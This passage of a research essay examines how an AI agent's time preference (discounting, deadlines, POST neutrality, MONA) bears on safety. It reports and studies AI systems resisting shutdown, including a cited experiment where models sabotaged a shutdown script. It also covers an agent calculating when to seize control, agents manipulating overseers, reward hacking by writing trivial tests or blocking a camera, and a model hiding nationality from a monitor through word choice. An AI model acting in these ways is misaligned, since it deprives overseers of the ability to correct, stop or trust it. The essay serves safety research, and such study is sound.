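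An agent with a moving deadline is itself a chain of this kind. By contrast, Redwood notes that an agent with ordinary discounting is willing at each step to hand control to itself at the next. This makes the agent more predictable, but it also makes it easier for the agent to carry out a long scheme once it has a reason to start one.

### Harm before and after the deadline

A short-term goal can be harmful in itself. An agent that wants as much money as possible in a bank account by tomorrow could steal it or blackmail someone today. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent seeking its overseer's approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer, even by altering their brain chemistry. One response is to have the overseer judge each action in a state of mind that the action can't influence. But the overseer has to learn something about the action to judge it, and whatever they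 learn influences them. If the agent writes a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may be persuaded by reading it, but will struggle to predict its effects without doing so.

Any sequence of actions is the best one for some short-sighted goal. For example, an agent whose goal is not to press the button would refrain for purely short-term reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes such goals as unlikely in practice, but because they are possible, a short horizon alone does not guarantee safety.

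A short horizon also leads an agent to ignore damage that comes later. Suppose the accounts agent could gain an extra reward of 1 by deleting the company's backups, but losing the records would bring a reward of −1,000,000 a week later. An agent with an eight-hour deadline deletes the backups. A discounting agent with γ = 0.9 per hour also deletes them, because it counts the loss as only 0.02. With γ = 0.99 per hour, it counts the loss as about 185,000 and leaves the backups alone. But an agent patient enough to be deterred by the loss would also be patient enough to spend ten hours breaking into the reward log for 100 times its usual reward.

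A sooner-first agent ignores the loss if deleting the backups brings its next reward sooner. A minimum-time agent ignores even immediate damage unless that damage delays the event it is waiting for. For all of these agents, the designer could have someone predict the later damage and subtract it from today's reward. This protects the company only from damage that the person can foresee.

Ignoring consequences after the horizon can also lower the quality of ordinary work, because a fault that appears then doesn't reduce the reward the agent cares about. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AI systems that want to score well in training or evaluations may do work that looks good to whoever checks it, even if it has serious faults. The essay describes this as especially dangerous in AI safety research, which is hard to check.

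Still, short-sighted aims have advantages. An agent that cares only about the current task has no reason to wait years for a better opportunity, and it may not mind getting caught later. Redwood Research therefore expects people to notice its misbehavior early, and adds that developers could often satisfy such an agent with small rewards. But an outsider could also bribe it with small rewards, and a sufficiently capable agent might still take control because that was the most reliable way to secure even a small reward.

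### Power and the discount factor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how often gaining power is the best plan for an agent whose goals are unknown. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments, keeping more options open is best for most reward functions.

A small example shows why γ matters. An agent can go left into a corridor that leads to one room, or right into a corridor that leads to two. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each corridor and each room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, only the corridor's reward counts, so each direction is best half the time. As γ approaches 1, the room's reward matters far more than the corridor's, so going right is best about two thirds of the time, because two of the three rooms are there. With 99 rooms on the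 right, going right would still be best half the time at γ = 0, but about 99% of the time near γ = 1.

Turner and colleagues prove some of their results for every γ from 0 to 1, but these require a strict symmetry, in which the possible futures on one side include a copy of those on the other, as they do in this example. Their results for less regular environments hold at γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. For γ close to 1, they conjecture that the best plans tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of other agents.

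So the theorems don't show that very short-sighted agents usually have a strong reason to seek power. But a small γ doesn't rule out power-seeking. If the two corridors have exactly the same reward, an agent with any γ above 0 chooses based on the rooms and goes right two thirds of the time. An agent with a one-step deadline is indifferent between the corridors.

A short horizon may also change which kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. In one of its examples, moving down gives the agent more power than moving up if the discount factor γ is near 0, and less if γ is near 1.

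Power in this sense isn't always harmful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that agents avoid getting stuck in one state because it would limit their options. Turner and colleagues likewise expect most agents to avoid smashing a vase, since that would leave them fewer options. They also prove their theorems for agents that plan perfectly, and they count all possible reward functions, whereas developers try to choose good ones.

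Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice to seize control directly. An agent earns r at each step, with a probability p that people will switch it off. It can remove this risk forever by seizing control, which takes one step, costs C and always succeeds. The two options are worth:

seizing control = γr/(1 − γ) − C

carrying on = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

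If p is 1% and γ is 0.99, seizing control is worth 99r − C and carrying on is worth about 50r, so the agent seizes control if C is below about 49r. If γ is 0.9, seizing control is worth 9r − C and carrying on is worth about 9.2r, so the agent carries on even if C = 0. When C = 0, the two options are equal at γ = 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 here, a half-life of around seven steps. An agent with a deadline would seize control at C = 0 if its deadline were 15 steps or more.

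The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover lasts one step. If it took ten steps without reward, and nobody could stop it in that time, the threshold would rise from about 0.91 to 0.97. The faster a takeover is, the more short-sighted an agent can be and still gain from it.

### Whether long-term aims emerge anyway

Some critics think that a capable agent will acquire long-term aims even if its original goal is short-term. In one version of this argument, an agent that deals with rocks for short-term reasons will still learn that a rock lasts for years, because that is the simplest way to understand rocks. It therefore thinks about times far beyond its horizon. According to the critics, the same happens throughout its thinking, and some of its long-term planning will start to serve aims other than its original goal. They add that nobody knows how to separate thinking about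 the distant future from caring about it.

Defenders of short-sighted agents reply that an agent can know a rock will last without caring what happens to it. Many intelligent people are short-sighted. An AI could want paperclips so urgently that it would always take one now over 100 in a minute, however well it understood the next century. The critics accept that such an agent is possible but consider it very unnatural and expect it to be at least as hard to build as any other agent that doesn't seek power. The rock example shows that a short-sighted agent needs long-term knowledge, but it doesn't show that this knowledge will give the agent long-term aims.

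Redwood Research gives a stronger version of the argument, in which an AI mainly wants reward now but also has a weak long-term goal. If a scheme wouldn't reduce its immediate reward, the weak goal can determine what it does. The weak goal also matters more once the AI has nearly all the short-term reward it can get. If the AI reflects on its aims, the long-term goal may come to dominate, because wanting reward now gives the AI little reason to make sure it still wants immediate reward later.

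Long-term aims could also spread from one copy of a system to others. Redwood Research points out that one copy might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an especially ambitious task. It could then pass the goal on through shared memory files, messages or code. Copies that care only about the present have less reason to spread their own aims, so the ambitious goal might need to arise only once.

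This outcome isn't certain, because short-term aims can also give an agent reasons to shape what later copies want. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood acknowledges that changing an AI's aims also has short-term and medium-term effects, so it isn't clear that long-term aims would have the most to gain. Developers can also limit how copies communicate and keep checking their aims during use. But a deadline in an agent's original goal can't prevent the goal itself from changing, and an agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to stop a change that takes effect tomorrow.

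## How each preference bears on being shut down

If an agent's aims can change despite its deadline, people need to be able to switch it off. Whether the agent lets them depends partly on its time preference.

Suppose an agent has one goal, worth 1, which it will reach in 10 steps. There is a 10% chance that its operators will press a shutdown button at step 5, which would stop it from ever reaching the goal. The agent can first spend three steps disabling the button, which removes the risk but delays the goal to step 13.

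| Preference | Leaving the button alone | Disabling it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Worth 0.31 | Worth 0.25 | Leave it |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Worth 0.81 | Worth 0.88 | Disable it |
| Deadline, H = 10 | 90% chance in time | 0% chance in time | Leave it |
| Deadline, H = 20 | 90% chance in time | 100% chance in time | Disable it |
| Minimum-time | Infinite expected wait | 13 steps | Disable it |
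| Sooner-first | 90% chance at step 10 | 0% chance at step 10 | Leave it |

For a discounting agent, the three-step delay from disabling the button multiplies the goal's value by γ³, while leaving the button alone multiplies it by the chance that nobody presses it. So the agent disables the button if the chance of shutdown is above 1 − γ³, which is 27% at γ = 0.9 and 3% at γ = 0.99. This restraint is awkward because the agent tolerates the button only while people are unlikely to use it, and would start disabling it at once if it learned that its operators had decided to press it.

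The agent with a 10-step deadline leaves the button alone because it has no time to spare. With a 20-step deadline, it has enough time, so it disables the button however small the risk. With a moving deadline of 12 steps, the agent at first leaves the button alone, since step 13 is too far away to count. One step later, step 13 comes within the deadline, and the agent starts disabling the button. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, raise a similar worry about a "shutdown timer", which would make an agent prefer to shut down after a set time. There may be no duration long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

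The minimum-time agent resists shutdown most strongly. Because shutdown would make its wait infinite, it would spend 1,000 steps removing a one-in-a-million risk. A finite penalty D for failure weakens this resistance, but the agent still disables the button if D is above 40 steps. It may even resist a pause. If pressing the button only delayed the goal by 50 steps, the expected wait would be 15 steps if the agent left the button working and 13 if it disabled it. An agent that minimizes time can therefore resist interruption more than one that is indifferent to delay.

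How the designer scores shutdown can also reverse the result. Suppose they implement the minimum-time preference as a penalty of 1 per step, and shutdown stops the penalties. The agent then does best by getting someone to press the shutdown button immediately.

Only the sooner-first agent and the agent with a 10-step deadline leave the button alone at every chance of shutdown below 100%. Short-sightedness helps here only because resisting takes time, so if another program could disable the button without delaying the goal, all six agents in the table would prefer that it did.

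### Patience and the price of staying on

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control whether someone presses its shutdown button. Patience here means willingness to accept a loss at an earlier step for a gain at a later one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it is shut down. It also assumes that the agent can compare any two futures, that its rankings are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that they don't depend on which other options are available.

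Suppose an agent wants to discover facts and would rather discover 101 at step 2 than 50 at step 1. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it is shut down right after step 1 or after a second step in which it discovers nothing. It must then prefer discovering nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts at step 1 and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to stay on. A more patient agent would give up more. The theorem also covers agents that expect to do badly later and would give something up to be shut down sooner.

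On this definition the minimum-time agent is very patient, despite its hurry.

The theorem gives how much an agent would give up to resist shutdown, so a designer could still be safe by making resistance require a larger sacrifice. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach for this reason, but points out that an agent needs some patience to be useful. The required sacrifice can also be large. In the button example with γ = 0.9, a three-step delay in disabling the button is enough to deter the agent when the chance of shutdown is 10%, but the delay would have to be 22 steps when the chance is 90%.

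Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to a related theorem of Thornley's. The theorem shows, under similar assumptions, that an agent that would rather stay on reliably tries to prevent shutdown when trying has no downside for it. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down suggests that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's preferences might then want to stop. This is right about such an agent, but the agent with the button cares only about its goal. For that agent, a request is evidence that shutdown has become more likely, which makes resisting more attractive. Thorstad accepts that the reply fails for agents with little concern for people, but thinks that anyone who expects such agents has to argue for that expectation separately.

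### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's theorem about patience assumes that the agent can rank any two futures. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes building agents that can't rank some pairs. These agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's operation, from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent prefers earning $5 to earning $4 if both trajectories last 10 steps, but it has no preference between a 10-step trajectory and a 20-step one, whatever it earns in each.

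Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference differs from finding two options exactly equal. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they had found pistachio and mint exactly equal, adding the chips would have made them always choose the mint. A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved.

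In the real world, an action rarely fixes the date of shutdown and usually only changes the odds. Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as a customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. If so, this agent probably wouldn't resist shutdown at random. From this assumption and POST, Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality. If two options leave the same shutdown dates possible, and one is at least as good for every date and better for at least one, a neutral agent takes that one, regardless of how likely each date is.

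Suppose that disabling the button still leaves a tiny chance of shutdown at step 5, and that shutdown otherwise comes at step 20. If shutdown comes at step 5, the agent gets nothing whether or not it disables the button. With shutdown at step 20, disabling the button delays the goal from step 10 to step 13, which lowers its value from 0.35 to 0.25 at γ = 0.9. A neutral agent therefore leaves the button alone, even if there is a 99% chance that someone will press it.

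Without a preference for an earlier reward (γ = 1), the goal would be worth the same at step 10 as at step 13, so the agent would lose nothing by disabling the button, and Neutrality wouldn't rule it out. With any γ between 0 and 1, the delay lowers the goal's value. With a 20-step deadline, the agent loses nothing from the delay unless shutdown might also come at step 11 or 12, in which case the delay would make it miss its goal.

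Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent whether to invest. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 one step later, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Taking $1 is better if shutdown comes early, and waiting is better if it comes late. With some further assumptions about consistent choice, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent picks the option X with the highest value of

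u₁(X) + u₂(X) + u₃(X) + …

Here u₁(X) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length 1, and so on for each possible length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X. In the example, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

Designers can make some lengths count for more by training the agent to trade gains at one length against gains at another at a chosen rate. The agent then acts as if it had a fixed chance of surviving to each date. An agent that discounts because it might not survive has a reason to improve its chances, whereas a Neutrality+ agent acts as if it couldn't. It can act this way without believing anything false, even when it knows that it could delay its shutdown.

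### One reward with two discount factors

Thornley and colleagues train agents towards POST with a reward they call DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times and can't remember its earlier runs. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c brings a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at this length. The constant λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1.

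With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the first run's reward counts in full. In the second run, the reward is multiplied by 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and by 1.05 if it switches. After ten runs of one length, the multiplier is 0.59 for repeating it and 1.69 for switching. Alternating would earn more reward, but the agent doesn't know which run it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest expected reward over two or more runs chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

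The ordinary discount factor γ still gives the agent a reason to finish sooner within a run, while λ reduces the reward for choosing the same length too often. The first experiments used γ = 0.95 and the later neural-network experiments used γ = 0.99, so neither set depended on extreme short-sightedness.

### From small grids to language models

Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on very simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main grid, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each.

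Neutrality was the entropy of an agent's choices between lengths, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 and the ordinary agents, which nearly always pressed the button, averaged 0.20. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. The DReST agents scored 0.90 and the ordinary agents 0.94.

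A designer will rarely know m exactly, so the team also trained agents without using m while varying the value of one of two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to about an 89-to-11 split, even when one coin was worth ten times the other.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, April 2026) extended the work to neural networks, using 976 training grids and 200 test grids with new designs. With two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the test grids, and the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 under both algorithms, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

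They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written multiple-choice versions of the grids. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option the other 564 times. The same model with ordinary training always chose the best long option.

A further test gave the models a chance to influence a human overseer. In one question, a model that left the overseer alone had a 90% chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of late shutdown with 46. If it influenced the overseer, it had a 25% chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of late shutdown with 30. Influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5 but yields fewer coins whether shutdown is early or late, so a neutral agent would always refuse. Over 100 such questions, the ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time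 and the DReST model 47%.

That is a large drop, but 47% is close to the 50% a model would score by guessing between two options, and DReST training rewards random choice. The team later ran a better test on two larger models, with 500 questions. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing can't explain results so far below 50%. But the Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have brought more coins at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than Neutrality.

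### The costs of neutrality

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores its effect on how long it runs. In reply to a similar example, Thornley points out that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, and the agent has no preference between lengths. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still want the extra money.

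The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one averages 3, but both get the maximum score. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss can be even greater when shutdown is uncertain. A neutral agent wouldn't give up $1 to raise its chance of staying on from 1% to 99%, even if staying on would earn it a million dollars.

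Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad finds little evidence that they will. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models were solving maths problems when they learned that a script would soon shut them down. The three most capable resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that none of the models could have caused serious harm.

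Neutral agents can also be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it stays on, it earns another $100. The expected total is $100 for honest work and $3 for theft, but the neutral agent steals because theft brings an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. This works for a $2 theft, but not for harm that people can't undo.

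In some situations resisting isn't costly in the sense that Neutrality requires. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, which is a reason to have several ways of shutting it down. An agent that has resisted and is still running may also conclude that it is powerful and can achieve more than it thought, which makes resisting look better at that trajectory length. Thornley expects such an agent to make only a feeble attempt, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

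Neutrality can also fail to prevent an agent from committing in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent will soon receive either good news, that it could earn $3 at step 3 but will probably be shut down first, or bad news, that it will stay on but earn nothing at that step. It can build a robot now that will resist shutdown for it, but only after good news. The robot makes profitable futures a larger share of those in which the agent stays on, which raises the agent's expected earnings in those futures from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If both lengths count equally, a Neutrality+ agent builds it at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley replies that such commitments will usually cost more than they are worth, and that the cheapest ones will usually be easy for people to notice.

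POST doesn't give an agent a horizon either. Suppose the accounts agent might run for 8 hours or 100 hours, and gives both lengths equal weight. Honest work earns 1 an hour, so it scores 8 + 100 = 108. Breaking into the reward log takes 10 hours and then earns 100 an hour, so it scores 0 + 9,000 = 9,000. The agent therefore breaks in. It wouldn't use any resources to avoid shutdown, so its operators could still stop it if they noticed in time. An 8-hour deadline would remove its reason to break in.

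## Building the preference into a system

A designer can build the accounts agent's eight-hour deadline into the training objective, the score that training adjusts the system to increase, or into a planner, a part of the program that searches through possible plans and picks the best one. The designer can also describe the preference in words, then either train the system to follow the description or include it in the system's instructions.

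A planner uses exactly the deadline its designer sets, whereas training and written descriptions work only if the system learns the preference the designer intended.

### What training leaves open

Suppose the designer trains the agent in 100-step episodes with γ = 0.99. The training program adds up the discounted rewards through step 100 and leaves out those from the next episode. So γ determines how much a reward at step 60 counts relative to one at step 10, but it doesn't affect how much a reward at step 101 counts.

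This training could produce an agent that ignores everything after step 100 or one that keeps discounting at 0.99 past that boundary. The two behave identically in training as long as nothing in one episode affects the next, but they can behave differently in use, where the work may continue without a break. If rewards arrive steadily, steps after the boundary get 37% of the second agent's total weight at the start of an episode and 90% when ten steps remain.

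Participants in an online discussion disagreed about which agent training would produce. One argued that an agent that gives up reward now to help the next episode gets a lower score now. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes, would therefore keep making the agent more short-sighted until it cared only about the current episode. The other replied that this argument relies on a strict boundary between episodes. If an agent trains in the real world, where its actions can affect later episodes, it would naturally learn to keep using something like its discount factor. The first argument seems right wherever training includes choices in which helping the next episode reduces the current reward, such as the button that gives 1 now but takes away 10 later. Without such choices, the two agents would get the same score.

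Even within an episode, the agent's preferences may not match the objective. A discount on late rewards could teach the accounts agent to value later rewards less, or just to work quickly out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers also succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks (unwanted ways of getting a high reward) that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

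### A planner that stops after N steps

Holtman's short-horizon agent avoids this gap by computing its plan afresh at every step. It adds its latest observation to a record, which a learning system uses to predict how the world responds to actions. The agent uses those predictions to build a model of the future that starts from the present and ends N steps later. It finds the plan that earns the most reward in that model, carries out the first action in the real world, and starts again. Because the deadline moves forward with each step, the agent can change its mind about what it planned earlier.

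The N-step limit gives the agent no reason to remove it, even though it reduces the agent's long-run reward, because the search includes no reward after step N. Holtman answers a similar worry about a related design, whose planner does not take the agent's off switch into account, by distinguishing the real agent from the imaginary agent inside the model. Only the imaginary agent maximises the designer's reward, while the real one carries out whatever action the search returns. The same distinction applies to an agent with the N-step limit.

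This removes the direct incentive, but the limit could still fail in other ways. Holtman lists three for the related design: the agent may have some other reason to interfere with a safeguard, its predictions may be wrong, or it may damage the safeguard while trying random actions to learn. As an example of the first, a plan to threaten people into helping might produce reward well within N steps.

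The related design also stops automatically after a set number of steps, but its planner chooses actions as if the agent would run forever, so the agent has no direct reason to hurry before the stop or to prevent it. A designer can therefore limit how long an agent runs without giving it any preference about that limit.

Holtman's planner assigns no value to anything beyond the edge of its model. Adding an estimate of later prospects at that edge, as chess programs do, would make the agent far-sighted. Many language-model agents have no separate search procedure for a designer to edit, so the limit on how far ahead they look has to come from training or instructions.

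### An agent whose rewards are final before the door opens

Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent also plans explicitly, but it relies on physical confinement as well as its objective. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave the room early, the computer gives the remaining steps rewards of 0 before it opens the door, so the episode's total reward can no longer change.

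The agent therefore has an incentive to keep the operator inside. If it expects a reward of 0.8 per step and 20 steps remain, the operator's early exit reduces its expected total reward by 16. A time limit on each episode caps this loss.

To learn, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that the mentor controls an episode falls towards zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

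The walls do not ensure that the agent learns correctly what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside the walls that later changed the memory, so its rewards would not be final.

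Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict events *during* an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by β, a number below 1. If the outside world affects the episode's rewards, a hypothesis has to model that world as well as the room, which should take more memory. Assuming it does, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

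The weak point is that the result holds only eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans. They also accept that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers instead of correct ones, and that it might threaten the operator with harm outside. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could avoid the threatened harm by doing nothing after leaving.

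### Agents that end the episode to stop the costs

The boxed agent never gains by ending an episode early, because its rewards are never negative. The usual way to build a minimum-time preference is to give the agent a penalty for each step, which can make ending early worthwhile. Suppose the accounts agent loses 1 point for each step until the episode ends. Closing the books takes 20 steps and scores −20, while crashing its own program takes 2 steps and scores −2, so the agent crashes the program.

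The designer wanted the agent to minimize time-to-reward, which is infinite if the agent crashes. But the step cost penalizes the time until the episode ends, whether the agent reaches the reward or crashes.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an ideal agent that knows how its environment works. They treat the agent as ended when it receives no more observations, and show that this affects its choices exactly as earning 0 forever would. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it avoids any action that is certain to end it. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse what the agent does, although it would change nothing for an agent that was sure to keep running.

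*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a simple one in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. The agent should end the episode at once if every step gives a reward of −1, and keep going if every step gives +1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards short episodes will appear to succeed on the first version but fail the second.

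The problem also appears in simulated robots. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a pendulum task in which the episode ends early if the pendulum leaves a permitted region. Training to minimise costs created a solution that drove the pendulum out of the region. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a target while avoiding pillars. It receives a small penalty at each step and a larger one for its distance from the target. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm came to collide 100% of the time if it trained without the study's extra safety term. A plausible explanation is that it collided to escape the penalties, though it may have failed to learn for some other reason. The researchers then let the episode continue after a collision and added a penalty for every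 step inside a pillar.

A designer can penalize the agent for ending without the reward or give it a bonus for every step it keeps running. In the accounts example, any crash penalty above 18 makes closing the books the better choice. If the job took 200 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 198, so the designer needs some idea of how long the job takes when done honestly.

The bonus is harder to get right. If it is 0.5 a step, the agent loses 0.5 a step and still prefers to crash. If it is 1.5, the agent gains 0.5 a step, so it earns 10 by closing the books at step 20 and 500 by delaying for 1,000 steps. On its own, a constant bonus either leaves the agent with a reason to crash or removes its reason to hurry. A bonus large enough to stop the crash also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

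Ready-made training environments differ in how they reward the step on which a failure ends the episode. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses three simulated robots. On that final step, one robot's reward includes a penalty of 1, another's is zero, and the third's still includes the usual bonus of 1 for being "healthy". A designer who adds the same penalty for each step to all three would therefore create three different incentives to fail.

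### MONA: optimising one step at a time

A reward for a single step avoids both the waiting and the escape, but on its own it teaches an agent nothing about the future. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gets the foresight from an overseer. It replaces the discounted sum of later rewards with the overseer's approval, so the value of an action is

immediate reward + approval

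The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, this objective gives the agent an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

*MONA* compared its method with ordinary training in three experiments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

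In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. There were 649 training problems, and each method was run ten times. Ordinary training led to trivial tests, and *MONA* produced the better programs.

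Suppose, for example, that thorough tests score 0.8 and the program then scores 0.4, while trivial tests score 0.7 and the program then scores 0.9. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.2 and 1.6, and favours trivial tests. *MONA* compares only the test scores, 0.8 and 0.7, and favours thorough ones. If both kinds of test scored 0.8, *MONA* would favour neither, and the result would depend on the model's existing habits. David Lindner, who worked on *MONA*, said in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP that he thought the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although it was prompted to assess only correctness. He said the team hadn't tried a scorer that rewarded correctness alone.

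In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. *MONA* averaged about 0.4 and ordinary training averaged more, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both.

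The ordinary model had learned to hide nationality in its choice of words. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the *MONA* model's did not. They ran each method five times.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want one box in the hole. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An agent that looked one step ahead and received approval based on the intended behavior never learned the hack, but agents that looked further ahead did.

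Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. Ordinary training led to 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while *MONA* led to 0% and 99.9%. One of the team's three ordinary runs never learned to hack. When they started *MONA* from a network that always hacked, it unlearned the hack, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering it.

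### How far ahead the agent can safely look

*MONA* can also optimise over M steps instead of one, with the overseer's approval replacing the rewards beyond them. Unlike a discount factor, M sets a hard limit on how far ahead rewards count. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead improved performance but made hacking more common. The agent could safely look further ahead when it needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one. This fits the rule that the horizon has to be shorter than the quickest harmful scheme.

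Even with perfect optimisation, the limit does not guarantee that the agent will avoid long hacks. If the first half of a hack earns high reward within M steps, the agent may carry it out for that reward, which then puts the second half within its horizon. A longer horizon can also earn less reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

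The preference can also be hard to recognise in the code. Heath's version sets γ = 1, which would normally make an agent value later rewards as much as immediate ones, and gets its short horizon by splitting each run into separate pieces.

### What approval costs

In theory, *MONA* need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do from each new situation. In practice, they expect it to earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would be unlikely to have approved it.

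Checking the approval against results to improve it can bring the hacking back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its score served as approval for the rewritten application. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy used that information in its decisions.

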